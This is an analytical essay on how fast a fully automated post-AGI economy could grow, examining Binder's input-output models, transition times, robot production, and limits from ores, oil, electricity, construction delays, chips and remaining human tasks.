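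The estimate may be too high in another respect. The model takes its capital figures from official accounts that value machines and buildings after depreciation. An old machine can be worth half its original price and still make as many parts as a new one. Binder notes that much of the measured depreciation comes from better machines coming out rather than from physical wear. A new factory has to buy all its machines at full price, so it may need more capital than the accounts suggest.

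The possible error is large. If the machines in the two-industry example had lost a third of their value but none of their output, the 140 units of capital in the accounts would have cost 210 units new. Growth would then be between 0.38 and 0.48 a year, depending on how many machines wear out, and the doubling time would rise from 1.1 years to between 1.5 and 1.8. Real machines become slower and less reliable with age, so the true correction is probably smaller.

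The tables also count goods in dollars, while a factory needs tonnes of steel and particular machines. Using dollars doesn't change the calculated growth rate if each industry makes one uniform product. For instance, counting the example's materials in half-units would double the number that go into each machine and halve the capital needed to make each half-unit, so growth would still be 0.61.

Dollar figures are misleading when one category covers different products. Machinery includes both lawnmowers and machine tools, and a fast-growing economy would need far more machine tools. The American tables separate purchases into 398 industries, but the figures for each industry's capital needs come from only about 70 broader groups. A specialised industry that needs unusually expensive equipment can therefore look average.

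Ireland is an extreme case of misleading dollar values. Multinational companies report profits there from factories in other countries, which makes Irish output look very large compared with the capital in Ireland, so the model gives Ireland a growth rate of 1.14 a year. The United States could have a milder version of this problem in industries such as electronics, where American companies design many products but leave much of the production to factories in Asia.

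There is some evidence that input-output tables can predict physical needs. Wassily Leontief, who developed them, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was within a couple of percentage points. But that task was easier because the American economy of 1950 was fairly similar to that of 1945, whereas Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes 16 times as much of its output to machinery as today's economy does.

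### Assuming that the robots work

All of these calculations assume capable robots. Binder argues that capable robots follow from assuming AI that can do any mental job, because such an AI would need to understand space, predict how objects move and react in real time, which are the same skills it needs to control a robot.

Binder also argues that the hardware is already good enough. Remotely controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons and underwater construction crews use similar machines. Amputees with simple two-fingered hooks have farmed and welded. Machines could also do many jobs without hands, for example with a tool fixed directly to the end of an arm.

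These examples show that fairly simple hardware can do skilled work under good control, but not that it can do so cheaply, at full speed and for thousands of hours without repair. A nuclear laboratory can accept a slow and expensive arm because the alternative is exposing a person to radiation, but a factory that has to produce its own value within two years cannot. Better software would not make the materials in Tesla's fragile robot hands last longer, although it might help engineers design better hands.

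These growth rates therefore assume a technology that nobody has built. The forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder similarly concedes that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth may be right, but only if full automation does not happen, and that is a prediction about technology more than about economics.

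## How long would the change from today's economy take?

A fully automated economy that ends up doubling every year or two would probably need four or five years for its first doubling, because it would start with almost no capable robots and too little construction and machinery. Those two industries make up less than 6% of American output now, compared with more than a third in the fastest-growing mix of industries. These estimates are for a whole economy, not a single product.

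### Why growth starts slowly

Suppose an economy has 100 machines and a tenth of them wear out each year. The machine industry owns 16 and uses each to make 0.7 new machines a year, while the other 84 make consumer goods. The economy makes 11.2 machines a year, but 10 of those replace worn-out ones, so it grows by only 1.2% a year.

Now let robots remove the need for workers, and let owners put every spare machine into the machine industry. They keep replacing the 84 machines that make consumer goods, so nobody's consumption falls. After t years the total is

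machines = 98 + 2 × e^(0.6t)

| Year | Machines | Share owned by the machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16% |
| 2 | 105 | 20% |
| 4 | 120 | 30% |
| 6 | 171 | 51% |
| 8 | 341 | 75% |

The final growth rate is 0.6 a year, which means doubling every 1.2 years. But the first doubling takes 6.6 years, because in the early years most new machines replace old ones. The second takes 1.8 years.

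### An automated sector that starts from nothing

Binder's simplest model of the transition works in a similar way. Investors start a fully automated sector with no capital and send it a share s of national output each year. The sector also reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows by

dK/dt = gK + sY

where g is the Von Neumann growth rate and Y is the output of the existing economy, which stays constant. Starting from zero, the solution is

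K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If c is the capital-output ratio, the sector then needs capital of cY, which gives

time to double = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

American private investment is about 18% of national output, but only about 13% of output goes into buildings, equipment and housing. Most of the rest of the economy makes things that robot factories cannot use, so 0.13 is roughly the largest realistic value of s. The table shows how many years the first doubling would take if c is 3, which is about the current American figure.

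| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1.3% | 14.2 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

At a growth rate of g = 0.6 per year, cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the first doubling take less than three times as long. Halving the investment halves the sector's size at every date, which delays its growth by at most one doubling time, or 1.2 years. The growth rate matters more than the amount invested because it sets the length of every doubling.

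The model's value of 3 for c is probably too high, because it includes houses and offices, which robot factories don't need. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year from its own output must produce at least 0.6 of its capital's value each year, so its ratio of capital to output can be at most 1.67. With that figure, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5.

This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that 13% of output is available in whatever form the new sector needs. Much of today's investment goes into houses, but a robot factory needs machine tools.

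### Seventy-one industries

To deal with this problem, Binder also modelled the transition using American data for 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to install new equipment. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. The planner can invest only what is left after supplying every industry with materials, replacing worn-out machines and keeping consumption at its present level.

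The planner's goal hardly affects what to build in the early years. Whether the aim is more electricity or more shoes, the quickest way to get a lot of it is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey also does best to take the motorway, even if it is slightly out of the way.

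Industries grow at such different speeds that there is no single date when the economy doubles. Machinery and metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which include electricity, are the slowest of the important industries. Since everything needs energy, utilities are a reasonable measure of the size of the economy.

| Assumptions | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling | Third doubling | Final doubling time |
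|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour free, present hours | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computing included, present hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Robots and computing included, emergency hours | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

Paying for robots and computing adds only about 0.2 years to the first doubling, while running plants day and night shortens it by almost two years, from 4.3 years at present hours to 2.4. These figures assume no delay between investment and output, but factories and power stations take time to build. An average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years would lengthen the first doubling to about 4 years with plants running day and night, and to more than 4.3 years at present hours.

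Energy is slow to scale up partly because the power system is already large, so doubling it takes far more new equipment than doubling a small industry such as machine tools. Power stations also need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. The energy used to build them is less of a problem. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* calculates that, with current technology, electricity generation has a payback time of about 30 days, almost the same as machine tools. In that version of the model, free energy would raise the highest growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

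### Can existing factories be converted?

American industry converted many factories in the Second World War, and doing so again could shorten the slow start a little. In the 71-industry model, the planner can take existing buildings and machines apart and use their components elsewhere. Even if almost nothing is lost in the process, this brings forward the first doubling of utilities by at most a few months.

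The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but much of it is housing, offices, shops and hospitals. People are using most of these, and houses would be little help in making steel even if they were empty. Consumers could free up factories by delaying purchases of cars and appliances, but durable goods are less than 2% of consumption, so this would have a negligible effect.

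Converting existing factories could have a larger effect on the output of a single product. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that the world's car plants could be converted to make about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps reaching that rate in under five years. The estimate is based on weight. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If half of that capacity could be converted and each robot weighs 80 kg, the plants could make about 840 million robots a year.

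Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make, though. A simple humanoid needs 22 reducers, so making 840 million robots a year would take more than 18 billion. The world makes about 17 million a year, so supply would have to grow more than a thousandfold. A reader of Todd's post objected that the supply and flow of parts usually limit production more than the factory does, and the reducer figures support this. Todd accepts that a part such as a sensor could become the bottleneck, and that the increase would probably take much longer without converted car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings.

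Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's research note, are also more hopeful about conversion than the 71-industry model suggests. They expect the first robot makers to take over existing equipment, and robots to become cheaper to make before new factories are needed. This is plausible for robots, which would be a small part of the economy. Conversion would not work for electricity, because no other industry has many idle power stations to convert.

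### How much would people have to save?

Most of the utilities figures above assume that consumption stays at today's level while the economy grows. The share of output reinvested would then pass 60% by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth. A democratic government probably couldn't persuade people to accept that for long.

In another version of the model, people reinvest a fixed share of output, as long as consumption does not fall below today's level. The table gives the years until utilities double, with plants running at emergency hours.

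| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | about 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Saving more than about 70% of output brings no benefit, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. Even if people kept consuming four-fifths of output, about the same share as today, utilities would double in just under six years, assuming no delays.

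Saving has a larger effect on later growth. With a half-year delay, the second doubling takes 2.3 years if people reinvest half of output and 3.2 years if they reinvest 30%. Binder estimates that once the economy has its final mix, reinvesting half of output would double output every 20 months. Consumption would double just as often, so people would soon consume more than if they had saved less.

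Economists often estimate how much people would choose to save with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here ρ is how much less people value consumption a year later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose average estimate of η was 1.35. With that value and ρ close to zero, people would save about 1/1.35, or 74%, of output. They would save less if they thought a war or another disaster might destroy what they had built. With g = 0.59, ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, the economy would grow at 0.33 a year and double in about two years.

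The formula describes one planner choosing for everyone, but rivalry between countries could push saving higher. Suppose two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might therefore force its citizens to save more. The American war effort of the 1940s shows that a country can redirect much of its production, at least during a world war.

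A reader of the same post asked who would buy all these goods. People would want what the first few doublings produce. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. But people can only buy the goods if they have an income. If robots take over most jobs and a few owners receive the profits, demand will depend on what those owners want to build and on how much governments redistribute.

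### People directed by AI

Production could start growing before there are enough capable robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe an earlier stage in which AI does the planning and people do the physical work. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them on each task as they did it. AI could also use the recordings to redesign whole factories and coordinate large projects. They multiply three separate gains to estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold.

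| Source of the gain | Their factor | Basis for the estimate | A more cautious factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | people whose mental work AI has replaced | 1.4 |
| All three together | 12, rounded to about 10 | | 4.2 |

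The factor for individual workers assumes that instructions can bring nearly everyone up to the level of the very best. Some of the difference between workers comes from strength, dexterity and motivation, which instructions through an earpiece cannot provide. An assembly line's output also depends less on each worker's speed than on the speed of the slowest station.

Davidson and Hadshar were more careful with the factor for firms, going only two standard deviations above the average because AI could not quickly improve a firm's equipment. The studies they cite imply that a firm at that level is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. But top firms already have better machines and often better workers, so multiplying the gains for firms by the gains for workers counts some of the same advantage twice. General Motors' Framingham plant took only about 1.9 times as many hours as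 Toyota's Takaoka plant for the same car assembly tasks, which suggests a smaller number.

How much extra workers raise output depends on the equipment and parts available to them. In the production formula for American manufacturing, doubling labour with the same capital multiplies output by 2^0.47, or about 1.4. Adding a night shift could bring that factor closer to 2 if the plant can get twice as many parts.

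Multiplying the cautious factors gives about a fourfold increase, but existing equipment might prevent even that. A plant that runs 80 hours a week can little more than double its hours, so a tenfold increase would also require almost five times as much output from every machine-hour. Some plants lose enough time to breakdowns and scrap that they could make large gains, but a furnace or power station that already runs around the clock could gain little. A tenfold increase therefore looks too high for the economy as a whole without a lot of new equipment.

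Demand for factory workers could rise during this period, even as AI replaced people in offices. Higher prices for physical goods would make it profitable to reopen idle plants. Binder thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories while the boom lasted. Davidson and Hadshar are less sure what would happen to wages, because former office workers would be competing for the same jobs. A former accountant could learn to place phone components in a day but would need longer to learn to repair a grinding machine, so pay would probably rise most for technicians and electricians. For a few years, a shortage of skilled workers might limit production more than it does now.

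### How many robots, and how soon?

In the 71-industry model, at emergency hours, the number of robots reaches about 20 million around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. This would be a very sharp acceleration, since the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar.

Denain and Rivière reach similar numbers by looking at parts and factories. They consider production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible three years after a surge in demand, whereas the model's 20 million is the total number of robots in existence. If production grew steadily from 200,000 a year to their figure over those three years and then doubled during the fourth, there would be about 12 to 22 million robots by the end of that year, ignoring any that had worn out. The model is therefore at the upper end of what the supply chain might allow.

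The agreement between the model and Denain and Rivière's estimate is reassuring about the early years but doesn't confirm the later growth. The model assumes full automation from the start, while the growth to hundreds of millions depends on robots building other robots, and the estimate stops before they do much of that.

### What a perfect planner leaves out

The imaginary planner knows what every industry needs and starts investing in the right places on the first day, but real investors would first have to be convinced that the robots worked. A transformer maker might wait for firm orders before expanding, while a steelmaker expands too much. Even the War Production Board, which had legal powers over American industry, allotted some agencies more metal in 1943 than they could use.

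Better computers might not solve this problem completely. A reader of Forethought's podcast page *When will AI transform the physical world?* points out that prices help to work out the best use of resources, which a very capable AI could probably do itself. But prices also reveal what people want and what they would accept in return, which an AI may not be able to find out any other way. This matters less for steel and electricity than for consumer goods, so it may be a minor problem while most investment goes into heavy industry. It would be more serious if the government had to persuade millions of people to change jobs or sell their land.

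The model has only 71 broad industries, so it can also miss a shortage of one product, such as advanced chips. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* expected chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that this was doubtful, but accepted that the model might miss a chip bottleneck because its industries are so broad.

Other simplifications make the modelled transition too slow. The model starts from today's economy, although companies would probably have built many more robots and data centres by the time AI could do every job. It also keeps American trade at its present level, so the planner cannot import extra machine tools. A country that moved early could shorten its transition by buying them abroad, though the world as a whole could not.

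## Would materials, energy, chips or building time stop the growth?

These limits probably wouldn't stop a fully automated economy during its first few doublings, but together they would slow it. Allowing for poorer ores, costlier fuel and building delays lowers Binder's growth rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.59 a year, so output doubles in 14 months instead of 11. Energy could slow growth further, and chips are the hardest limit to judge. These limits apply less to the maker of a single product than to a whole economy, because a single manufacturer can usually outbid other buyers.

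### Poorer ores

Miners tend to use up the richest deposits first. Copper ore contained about 2% copper on average in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. At 0.5%, a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of rock. At 0.25% it takes 400 tonnes, so a mine needs about twice as many trucks and crushers to produce the same amount of metal. Smelting gets no harder, because mines first turn the ore into a concentrate of standard purity. Binder therefore uses a simple rule:

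mining capital per tonne of copper = today's capital × (0.5% ÷ new ore grade)

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Doubling the world's capital would therefore mean mining about as much again. The table's figures are based on the assumption that copper use grows in proportion to the economy.

| Size of the economy | Copper mined in total | Grade of the ore then being mined | Rock per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne |
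|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times | 4 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 8 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful because a tenfold economy would need another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, and estimates of the copper still in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, are around 5 to 6 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper also stops forming separate mineral grains and is dispersed through ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that the rule probably breaks down at around ten times today's economy.

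Before then, builders could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant. To carry the same current, an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times larger. The main drawback is the electricity needed for smelting, roughly 15 MWh per tonne of aluminium. If aluminium replaced all 23 million tonnes of copper that the world mines each year, smelters would need about 20 GW of constant power, roughly a thousandth of the world's energy use.

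Copper has little effect on growth in Binder's model even without aluminium. The next table shows the growth rate at emergency hours if mines and wells needed more capital for the same output. The starting rate is 0.79 a year.

| Industry that needs more capital | 2 times as much | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other metal mines | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
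| Oil and gas extraction | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| All mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

If copper and similar mines needed ten times as much capital, growth would fall by only about 2%. This implies that these mines hold about 0.25% of all capital in the fastest-growing economy, so even a large increase hardly changes the total. Binder expects these mines to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would reduce growth by about 0.02 a year.

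That estimate may be slightly low, because it includes an increase in the mines' capital but not in the energy they use per tonne. In Chile, copper grades fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013 while the mines' energy use rose by 46%. Some of that increase may have come from mining more copper.

### Metals that are hard to replace

A metal can limit production even if it makes up a small share of costs, just as a shortage of Nexperia's cheap chips stopped car plants. Binder's model measures goods in dollars, so it assumes that industry can always get more of a metal by spending more. But if every robot needed a gram of a metal and the world's mines could produce only ten tonnes a year, factories could make at most ten million robots a year, whatever they paid for the metal.

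Iridium comes close to this example. The world produces only seven or eight tonnes a year. One type of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kg per gigawatt. Even if all the iridium went into these machines, it would be enough for less than 20 GW a year. But another type, the alkaline electrolyser, needs none.

Dysprosium is more relevant to robots because it helps the strong magnets in motors withstand heat. It makes up only 2% to 4% of a magnet, but it comes mixed with other rare earths, and getting enough could mean processing 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted metals. Binder estimates that this would raise the capital needed per tonne about sevenfold in an economy ten times today's size. Motor makers could switch to ferrite magnets, which need no rare earths, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so the motors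 would be heavier or weaker.

Electronics also use gold and silver. A reader of Binder's post calculated that extracting today's quantities of these metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Electronics makers would use much less long before prices got that high, though some uses might be hard to give up.

Moorhouse's interview with Binder also covers why scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. The examples above support this, since each important metal has at least a partial substitute. The argument is weaker on timing. A carmaker can need up to a year to approve a different chip, and an economy that doubles every year might have to redesign its motors, cables and electronics at the same time. A shortage of one metal therefore seems more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

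### How long would oil last?

Oil would run short much sooner than most metals, because people burn it. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and machines that exist today.

Doubling that capital would take another 500 billion barrels of oil, or 700 to 1,000 billion including fuel burned for other purposes in the meantime. Quadrupling it would take 1,500 billion barrels for the new capital alone, which is all the remaining oil. An economy that kept today's methods would therefore run out of oil between its first and second doubling.

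Growth would not necessarily stop there. One reader pointed out that companies already turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel, though they would have to do so on a far larger scale. The reader added that smelters and power stations, which supply much of what construction needs, rely less on oil than on other fossil fuels. Binder replied that the limit applies only to today's production methods. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal for longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

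### Switching to electricity

Binder also calculated growth rates for an economy that uses no fossil fuels. Electric motors waste much less energy than combustion engines, so one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. But solar farms, batteries and reactors need more capital than today's power stations. The table uses projected 2030 costs and emergency hours, and assumes that a single energy source supplies the whole grid.

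| Energy source | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Today's fuels, oil and gas at five times the cost | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind without storage | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Four hours of batteries would not be enough to make solar power reliable, as a reader pointed out and Binder agreed. Solar panels produce nothing for about half of the day, while the factories in this version of the model run day and night.

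The table gives a rough idea of how more storage would affect growth. Adding four hours of batteries lowers growth from 0.68 to 0.45 a year, which implies that the economy needs about 50% more capital. If 12 hours took three times as many batteries, the economy would need about 150% more capital, and growth would fall to around 0.27 a year, for a doubling time of 2.6 years. This is probably too pessimistic, because some of the equipment in a battery storage plant depends on the plant's power, not on how many hours it can run. Factories could also do some of their most energy-intensive work during the day.

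Even 12 hours of storage would not cover a cloudy week. IEER (2024), an American energy research institute, finds that a few hours of lithium-ion storage is already common and often affordable, but that long periods with little sun or wind need separate planning. Fortune (2025) reports that American batteries could deliver about 26 GW in 2025, with forecasts of 120 to 150 GW. These figures measure how much power the batteries can supply at one moment, not how long they can sustain it.

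A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that electrification could slow growth more than the table indicates. It uses a version of the model without offices, in which replacing fossil fuels with solar power cuts growth with current technology from 1.15 to 0.48 a year. The payback time of electricity generation rises from 30 days to about 1.6 years, far longer than that of any other industry, so electricity becomes the binding constraint.

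Switching to electricity would therefore slow growth substantially, perhaps by half or more, but would not stop it. A mixed grid would probably do better than solar and batteries alone, because wind often blows at night and gas plants could cover the worst weeks while using far less fuel than they do now.

New power equipment can also be slow to arrive for financial reasons. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that the three largest makers of gas turbines expect to sell about 100 GW over five years for $100 billion. Together they invest only about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If buyers paid twice as much for faster delivery, the extra $100 billion would fund 20 years of investment at that rate. The makers could still need several years to expand, but at present their willingness to invest seems to limit them more than their ability to build.

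### How much does building time matter?

A half-finished factory ties up steel and machines without producing anything. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of the capital. In an economy that grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same capital could have grown almost fivefold in that time.

Suppose that each unit of working capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and that new capital takes L years to start working. The capital that starts working today then comes from what the economy produced L years ago:

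dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the economy grows steadily at rate g, its capital was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(-gL). This gives

g = a × e^(-gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so the easiest way to solve it is to guess and correct. With a = 0.8 and a construction lag of half a year, putting a first guess of 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 0.54. Putting in 0.54 gives 0.61, and further rounds settle at 0.59.

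L is the average wait, which is about half the building time because builders use some materials on the first day and others just before the plant opens. The table shows how fast the economy would grow if all its capital took as long to build as each kind of project.

| Project | Building time | Average wait (L) | Growth rate if a = 0.8 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | – | 0 | 0.80 | 10 months |
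| Tesla's Shanghai car plant | 168 days | 0.23 years | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Most factories | 1 to 2 years | 0.5 to 1 year | 0.59 to 0.49 | 14 to 17 months |
| Leading-edge chip plant | 2 to 4 years | 1 to 2 years | 0.49 to 0.38 | 17 to 22 months |
| Nuclear reactor | usually more than 5 years | more than 2.5 years | below 0.34 | more than 2 years |

A longer building time always slows growth but never stops it, because the economy can have more projects under way at once. If building took two years on average, unfinished projects would hold slightly more capital than all the working factories, mines and power stations combined.

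Long delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. Without a delay, doubling *a* from 0.8 to 1.6 doubles the growth rate. With a two-year delay, the same doubling raises the growth rate only from 0.38 to 0.54. An economy with very productive factories would therefore gain a lot from building them faster.

Real economies contain both slow and fast projects. About half of the capital in Binder's fastest-growing economy is buildings and other structures, and the rest is equipment. If structures take an average of six months to build and equipment takes about five weeks, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.66 a year. If structures take two years, it falls to 0.48.

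Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could finish most structures in three to six months. That seems optimistic as an average, since it would match or beat Tesla's Shanghai plant, which was built exceptionally quickly. Concrete usually takes about a month to reach full strength, however many robots are on the site.

Slow construction is a particular problem for nuclear power. Judging by the drop from 0.79 to 0.50 in the energy table, reactors would make up roughly 40% of all capital in an all-nuclear economy. If that capital were idle for an average of 2.5 years before use and everything else were ready immediately, growth would fall further, to about 0.33. Solar farms are much quicker to build, which partly offsets the cost of their batteries.

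### Could chips hold back everything else?

Every robot and data centre needs chips, and the most advanced chips come from a few very complex plants. A reader commenting on Binder's post thought it could be difficult to double chip production every year with today's technology, but did not expect this to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, answered that chip plants are a small share of the capital an economy needs, even if computing is expensive. If they take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. The formula for construction lags supports this. If chip plants and their machines are 2% of all capital and the rest has no delay, an average wait of two years for the chip plants lowers growth from 0.80 to 0.75, and a wait of four years lowers it to 0.64.

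The reader doubted that money could speed up such a complicated industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder's answer is strongest for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. It is weaker for the early years, when the world has only today's chip plants, because any extra ones would have had to be started earlier.

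Chip production has recently grown far more slowly than a doubling every year. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, cites an industry forecast that leading-edge capacity will grow by 14% a year. At that rate, it doubles in a little over five years. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work, combined with capable humanoid robots, would raise growth to only 17% or 18% a year over the next two to three years. Capacity would still take more than four years to double.

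Much of the delay comes from physical steps that AI cannot skip:

- **Lithography machines.** Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each costs about $300 million and has a lead time of 12 to 18 months. Assembly and installation take seven to nine months of that.
- **Production runs.** A silicon wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a single run can take months.
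- **Defects.** Engineers have to run real wafers, find out why some chips fail, adjust the process and try again. Reaching a good success rate has usually taken one to two years at leading-edge plants.

Robots would help less than in most factories, because these plants are already highly automated and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. The engineer also thinks that training could fix the shortage of technicians fairly quickly.

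*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, puts more weight on skilled labour. It finds that a shortage of skilled people will limit how much AI computing power the world can build by 2034, though it still considers a large expansion plausible. If this is right, full automation would remove one of the industry's main constraints, whereas on the engineer's view the industry would still mostly be waiting for machines.

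The engineer's estimate is for the next few years, and the essay calls it "ultimately a guess". It is little help in predicting what would happen if robots could also make lenses, lasers and other components for ASML's suppliers. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes such a case, in which robots mine the materials and build and run the chip plants, and the new chips then help to design better robots. The paper still predicts that time lags would make a very sudden change unlikely.

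*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* notes that the chip industry has outgrown the world economy for decades and has used its own better chips to design and make the next ones, without explosive growth. This gives some reason for caution, but the comparison with full automation is loose because people did most of the design and construction, and human customers decided how many chips to buy.

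Memory chips are another possible constraint. A different reader of Binder's post suggested that the market for computer memory is a good guide to shortages during rapid growth. AI systems need memory as well as processors, so extra lithography machines for processor plants would not help if memory makers could not keep up.

Older kinds of chip and better software could both reduce the need for advanced chips. Another reader asked whether industry could expand production of older chips more easily, since they don't need ASML's most advanced machines. These might be good enough for a robot's motor controllers and sensors, though perhaps not for the data centre that controls the robot. Better software could help more. If it doubled the useful work each chip could do every year, the work new chips could do would more than double each year, even with chip production growing at 14% a year.

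For now, chips look more likely than any common metal to delay the transition. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds that AI companies already need new data centres and more chip-making capacity to keep growing, and that these projects take several years. Whether chips would still limit growth after that depends mainly on how quickly ASML and its suppliers could expand with almost unlimited money and robot labour. Binder's model is too coarse to determine this.

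### Binder's combined growth rates

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the limits to its model one at a time. For mining, it doubles the capital that mines and wells need, to allow for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels. It then adds an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

| Limits included | Growth at emergency hours | Doubling time | Growth with no stops at all | Doubling time |
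|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Mining and fuel costs as well | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Building time as well | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy that reinvested everything to grow at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year. The estimate doesn't list chips separately, so these rates assume that chip production can keep up with everything else.

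The allowance for energy also looks too small. Doubling the cost of mining and fuel lowers growth only to 0.70 a year, whereas solar power with four hours of batteries, at 2030 costs, lowers it to 0.45. The same building delays lower it further, to about 0.40 a year, or a doubling time of 21 months. With 12 hours of batteries, the rough estimate falls to 0.25 a year, or a doubling time of about 2.8 years.

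The higher rates might apply at first, while the economy could still burn oil and gas. But at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy would quadruple in about 2.3 years, and by then it would have used up the remaining oil if it kept today's methods. So it would have to build much of its new electricity supply in those years, when construction crews and machine makers would already be in high demand.

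## Would the tasks left to people hold production back?

If some work still needed people, a whole economy could eventually run short of workers, however many machines it built. If people still did one task in 20, output might grow from about fourfold to twentyfold or more before it stalled. The amount of growth depends on how far machines can make up for scarce workers and on how many people can change jobs. A company that makes a single product can expand further before running short, because it can hire from other industries.

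### One bad seal

A task is a weak link if it holds down total output because other tasks cannot easily replace it. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model of production after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one was enough to destroy it. Leaving out capital, the model is

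expected output = q1 × q2 × … × qn × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker on each, and B is output per worker if every task is done perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's value that remains after a worker does one task. Kremer assumes that a firm cannot make up for low quality with quantity, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Suppose a product takes 20 tasks, each done by a different worker who preserves 95% of its value. The finished product then keeps 36% of its possible value. If machines did 19 of the tasks perfectly, it would keep 95%, and the one remaining worker would cause all the loss. That worker's skill would also matter more, since raising it from 95% to 99% would add 4 percentage points to the product's value, compared with 1.5 points before automation.

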